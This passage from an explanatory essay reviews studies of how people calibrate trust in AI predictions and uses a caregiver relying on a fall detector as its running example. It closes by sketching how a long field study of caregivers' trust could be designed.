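It is less clear whether the limitation introduction brought trust closer to accuracy. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six measures of the model's performance. The limitation and low-information groups differed on three of them, and the researchers call the results inconsistent. In all five groups, average trust was already statistically indistinguishable from the share of right predictions that participants had seen, so there was little average gap to close. The analysis also used each person's average over 15 cases, so it cannot show discrimination, meaning whether people trusted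 the right predictions more than the wrong ones. The data are public, so anyone could check this.

Trust fell by only about 0.03 over the 15 cases, and the drop could be due to chance once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, though their case-by-case model of calibration did not produce usable results.

However, participants saw only 15 outputs and never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The experiment therefore arguably did not test whether the daughter must see her detector succeed and fail for her trust to match its accuracy.

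Ratings of trust and trustworthiness were strongly correlated (0.93 out of a maximum of 1), and estimates of accuracy closely tracked both. Participants may not have distinguished between the three questions, so a future study would probably learn more by asking only one of these questions and recording what people do.

### Why the effect of the case sets looks so large

Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience influenced people most. They base this mainly on the share of variation between participants explained by the case sets and the introductions.

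| | Case sets | Introductions (additional) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in individual predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Distance between that trust and the model's performance | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Distance between the questionnaire score and the model's performance | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The 30.6% could reflect differences in the model's performance between sets rather than changes in trust, because the distance depends on both. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 0.80. If the model gets 12 of 15 predictions right in one set (80%) and nine of 15 in another (60%), the distance is zero for people who saw the first set and 0.20 for people who saw the second. The sets then explain all of the variation in distance, even though everyone's trust is the same.

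The questionnaire results suggest that this happened. The set people saw explained only 0.2% of the variation in their general trust, but 12.4% of the variation in the gap between that trust and performance. Most of that 12.4% must therefore come from the sets themselves.

By a rough calculation, small differences in accuracy between the sets could explain 31% of the variation in distance, even if trust did not depend on the set at all. Within a set, people's average trust in the predictions had a standard deviation of about 0.12. If distance were simply trust minus accuracy, the sets' accuracy would need a standard deviation of only about 0.08, or roughly one case in 15, to explain that much.

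The 6.4% for trust itself is easier to interpret because it does not include the model's performance. The cases seem to have affected people's trust, but only about as much as the introductions did (5.4%). This does not show that people trusted the more accurate sets more. They were not shown the right answers, so they could respond only to what was on the screen, and their trust may have differed because some sets had more decisive scores.

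### When lower trust is not better calibrated

Researchers who expect people to trust AI too much can easily mistake a fall in trust for an improvement. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues asked 121 American clinicians to diagnose strep throat from photographs and symptoms. For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Centor score, a familiar checklist that estimates the chance of strep. For the next four, they had a mock-up of an AI tool. One group saw the tool's accuracy figures beside each answer, while the other groups saw either the signs behind the prediction or similar cases.

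The clinicians who saw the accuracy figures rated their trust in the AI at 4.65 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score across all the clinicians. The AI was right about every patient, so lower trust matched its accuracy less well on these cases.

The figures may not have lowered trust. No group saw the AI's answer without supporting information, and trust did not differ significantly between the three AI displays. Gomez and colleagues think that clinicians trusted the Centor score more because they knew it and because professional bodies endorse it.

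Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions. The clinicians agreed with 69% of the AI's answers when they saw its accuracy figures, but with only 42% of the Centor score's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Centor score put the chance of strep at only 11% to 17% even for patients who had it. A clinician who read "17%" could reasonably answer "no strep", but the researchers counted that answer as disagreement.

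Even if some of the AI's answers had been wrong, a general fall in trust would not have shown better calibration. If trust falls by 0.10 for right and wrong answers alike, the difference in trust between them stays the same, and average trust moves closer to the AI's accuracy only if people trusted it too much to begin with.

### Warnings about mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which students and online participants decided whether invented tissue samples showed a disease. The correct answer depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same close mix of colours. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on those ten.

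| Experiment | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2: told that AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. People in the third experiment who worked without the AI were wrong on only 4% of the same samples, so even warned participants would have done much better alone.

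Another group in the first experiment learned that 80% of the advice was correct, which is the same fact framed positively. Participants in this group were wrong 20% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the error rate in either of the other groups.

Of the three groups in the first experiment, the one that best estimated the overall error rate also followed wrong advice most often. People in this group had received no information about accuracy, and they estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, when the true figure was about 17%. They were much like the hypothetical caregiver who judged her system's overall accuracy correctly but couldn't spot its mistakes.

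This task also suited warnings unusually well, because a participant who became suspicious could look at the sample again and see which colour was more common. The daughter can't look into her mother's living room from forty minutes away, so a warning will help her only if she can act on it, such as by ringing the neighbour.

Other general warnings have had mixed results. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice improved performance in only one of four experiments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and made estimates from images. In some versions, a constant disclaimer or highlighting of uncertain words made people follow wrong advice less often, but neither generally made them better at following right advice and rejecting wrong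 advice.

Showing the system's confidence in each output may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when people could see an AI's confidence in each suggestion, they relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This works only if confidence is generally higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

### Learning from the right answers

The clearest evidence for experience comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one of its four experiments, 420 American psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from a language model on five of them. On the first four, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued against a right answer that the student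 was very confident about. Only half of the students were told the right answer after each question.

The table shows how many of those who had conversations with the model gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

| First four pieces of advice | Learned the right answers | Did not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much warier of a model that had misled them. For students who did not learn the answers, the model's record made no significant difference. Seeing outputs alone was not enough, which fits what happened with the 15 skin lesions.

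Some students received only a one-line message with an answer, which is closer to a fall alert than a conversation is. Again, the model's record made a difference only for students who had learned the right answers. After four right hints, 25% of these students accepted the wrong hint, compared with 6% after four wrong hints.

The 67% is evidence of a weakness in learning from experience. Those students had good reason to trust the model because its first four answers had been right, and this made its first mistake more convincing. They learned from feedback how much to trust the model in general, but not which answer to doubt. A daughter whose detector has been right several times in a row could be misled in the same way.

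People's existing knowledge can help them judge individual answers. In two of the other experiments, Jones and colleagues looked at the first conversation, before the model had a track record. On questions where students had been confident in their answers, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where they had little confidence, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. A caregiver who knows her mother's routine may therefore be better at spotting a wrong alert about daily life than a wrong cancer score.

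Even with prompt feedback, clinicians can still accept many wrong AI recommendations. In a study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI advice on 21 fictional patients and learned after each one whether the advice had been right. They accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Their trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice on a scale from 1 to 7, but measuring trust alone would not have shown how often they still accepted that advice.

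People may also not learn how confident to be from seeing outcomes. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They learned the right answer after each of 100 judgements, then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. When they later worked alone, two of the three groups were still as overconfident as before. Only the group that had seen probabilities understating how often the AI was right became better calibrated. This result concerns people's confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in an AI. It also suggests a difficult choice for designers, because the display that improved calibration was misleading about the AI's accuracy.

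Long use without checking may make people worse at noticing mistakes. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 students and 563 online workers hospital discharge instructions beside an AI-written version, which was either accurate or wrong in three places. People who said they habitually relied on AI distinguished less between the accurate and inaccurate versions, and putting key passages in bold did not help. The study only measured this habit, so people who already check less may simply be the ones who come to rely on AI.

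### Why caregivers rarely find out

The experiments with useful feedback gave people a clear answer within minutes. Jones and colleagues point out that in ordinary life, feedback often comes late, has several possible causes or never comes. Caregivers face all three problems.

Serious events are rare. The daughter would need nearly three years to collect 59 alarms, and even then her record would be consistent with anywhere from about 9% to 27% of alarms being real. The manufacturer may have updated the software several times by then.

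The daughter may never learn of the detector's misses. It would miss one fall about every five and a half years, and if her mother got up unhurt and didn't mention it, the daughter would count that day as a success. She also can't always tell whether an alarm was correct. If her mother answers the phone and says she is fine, her mother may only have dropped a saucepan, or she may have fallen and be too embarrassed to say so.

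The more seriously caregivers take a system's warnings, the less they can learn from experience about its accuracy, because their actions may prevent the predicted event. Suppose a system predicts a high risk of a fall this week, and the patient's daughter moves in for a few days, clears the rugs and walks her mother to the bathroom at night. If her mother doesn't fall, the daughter can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or she prevented the fall.

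Even when nothing interferes, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted probability was right. If a model correctly predicts a 20% chance of a fall in the next week, the week will usually pass without one.

People who wear a health device can compare its readings with how they feel. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people aged 61 to 76 in China who had used one for at least four months. One participant believed a poor sleep score only when tired. Another trusted the device more when running than when sitting. These rules are sensible, but Meng and colleagues warn that a reading can match how someone feels and still be wrong. Participants also took price, brand and busy graphs as signs of quality.

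A caregiver at a distance doesn't have even this check. She can't feel her mother's tiredness or heartbeat, so she has more reason to judge the detector by its brand or how professional the app looks.

A manufacturer could supply some of the missing experience. Before the daughter uses the detector, the app could show her 20 recorded alarms from other homes, have her say what she would do about each, and then show her what had happened. About three of the 20 should be real, or she would learn the wrong error rate. Several should come from homes with visitors, so that she learns to be more doubtful of alarms when visitors are present. Nobody has tested such practice with caregivers, but four questions with answers were enough to change how far the students followed the model.

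### What a long field study would have to measure

A study in real homes could compare four groups of caregivers at random. One would get a capability statement, another would get regular reports on which alarms had been real, a third would get both and the last neither. The researchers would need to record:

- **What actually happened.** They need a source other than the detector, such as a second sensor or a weekly conversation with the patient. It has to cover days without alarms too, or missed falls will stay hidden.
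- **Trust before the outcome is known.** A one-question survey on the phone could appear with the alert, as long as it never delayed a response. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) recommends repeated surveys of this kind, combined with real decisions, over a single trust rating.
- **What the caregiver did.** This includes how long she took, whether she rang or travelled, and whether she gave up other checks, such as the evening phone call.
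- **What she found out, and when.** Two caregivers with the same detector may have very different evidence about it.

The study would also have to be large. At the rates in the example, 200 homes would produce about 690 real alarms, 3,600 false alarms and 37 missed falls in a year. That is enough to compare the groups' trust in real and false alarms. But each caregiver would receive only three or four real alarms, too few to measure accurately how well each one tells real alarms from false ones.

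The researchers could not ethically withhold alarms about real falls to see what would have happened. With risk scores, families who take precautions may prevent the falls that would have shown whether the scores were accurate. To reduce this problem, the researchers could give every family the same practical help and vary only whether the family saw the score. The number of falls would then depend much less on how seriously each family took the score, and the researchers could compare trust with outcomes more fairly.
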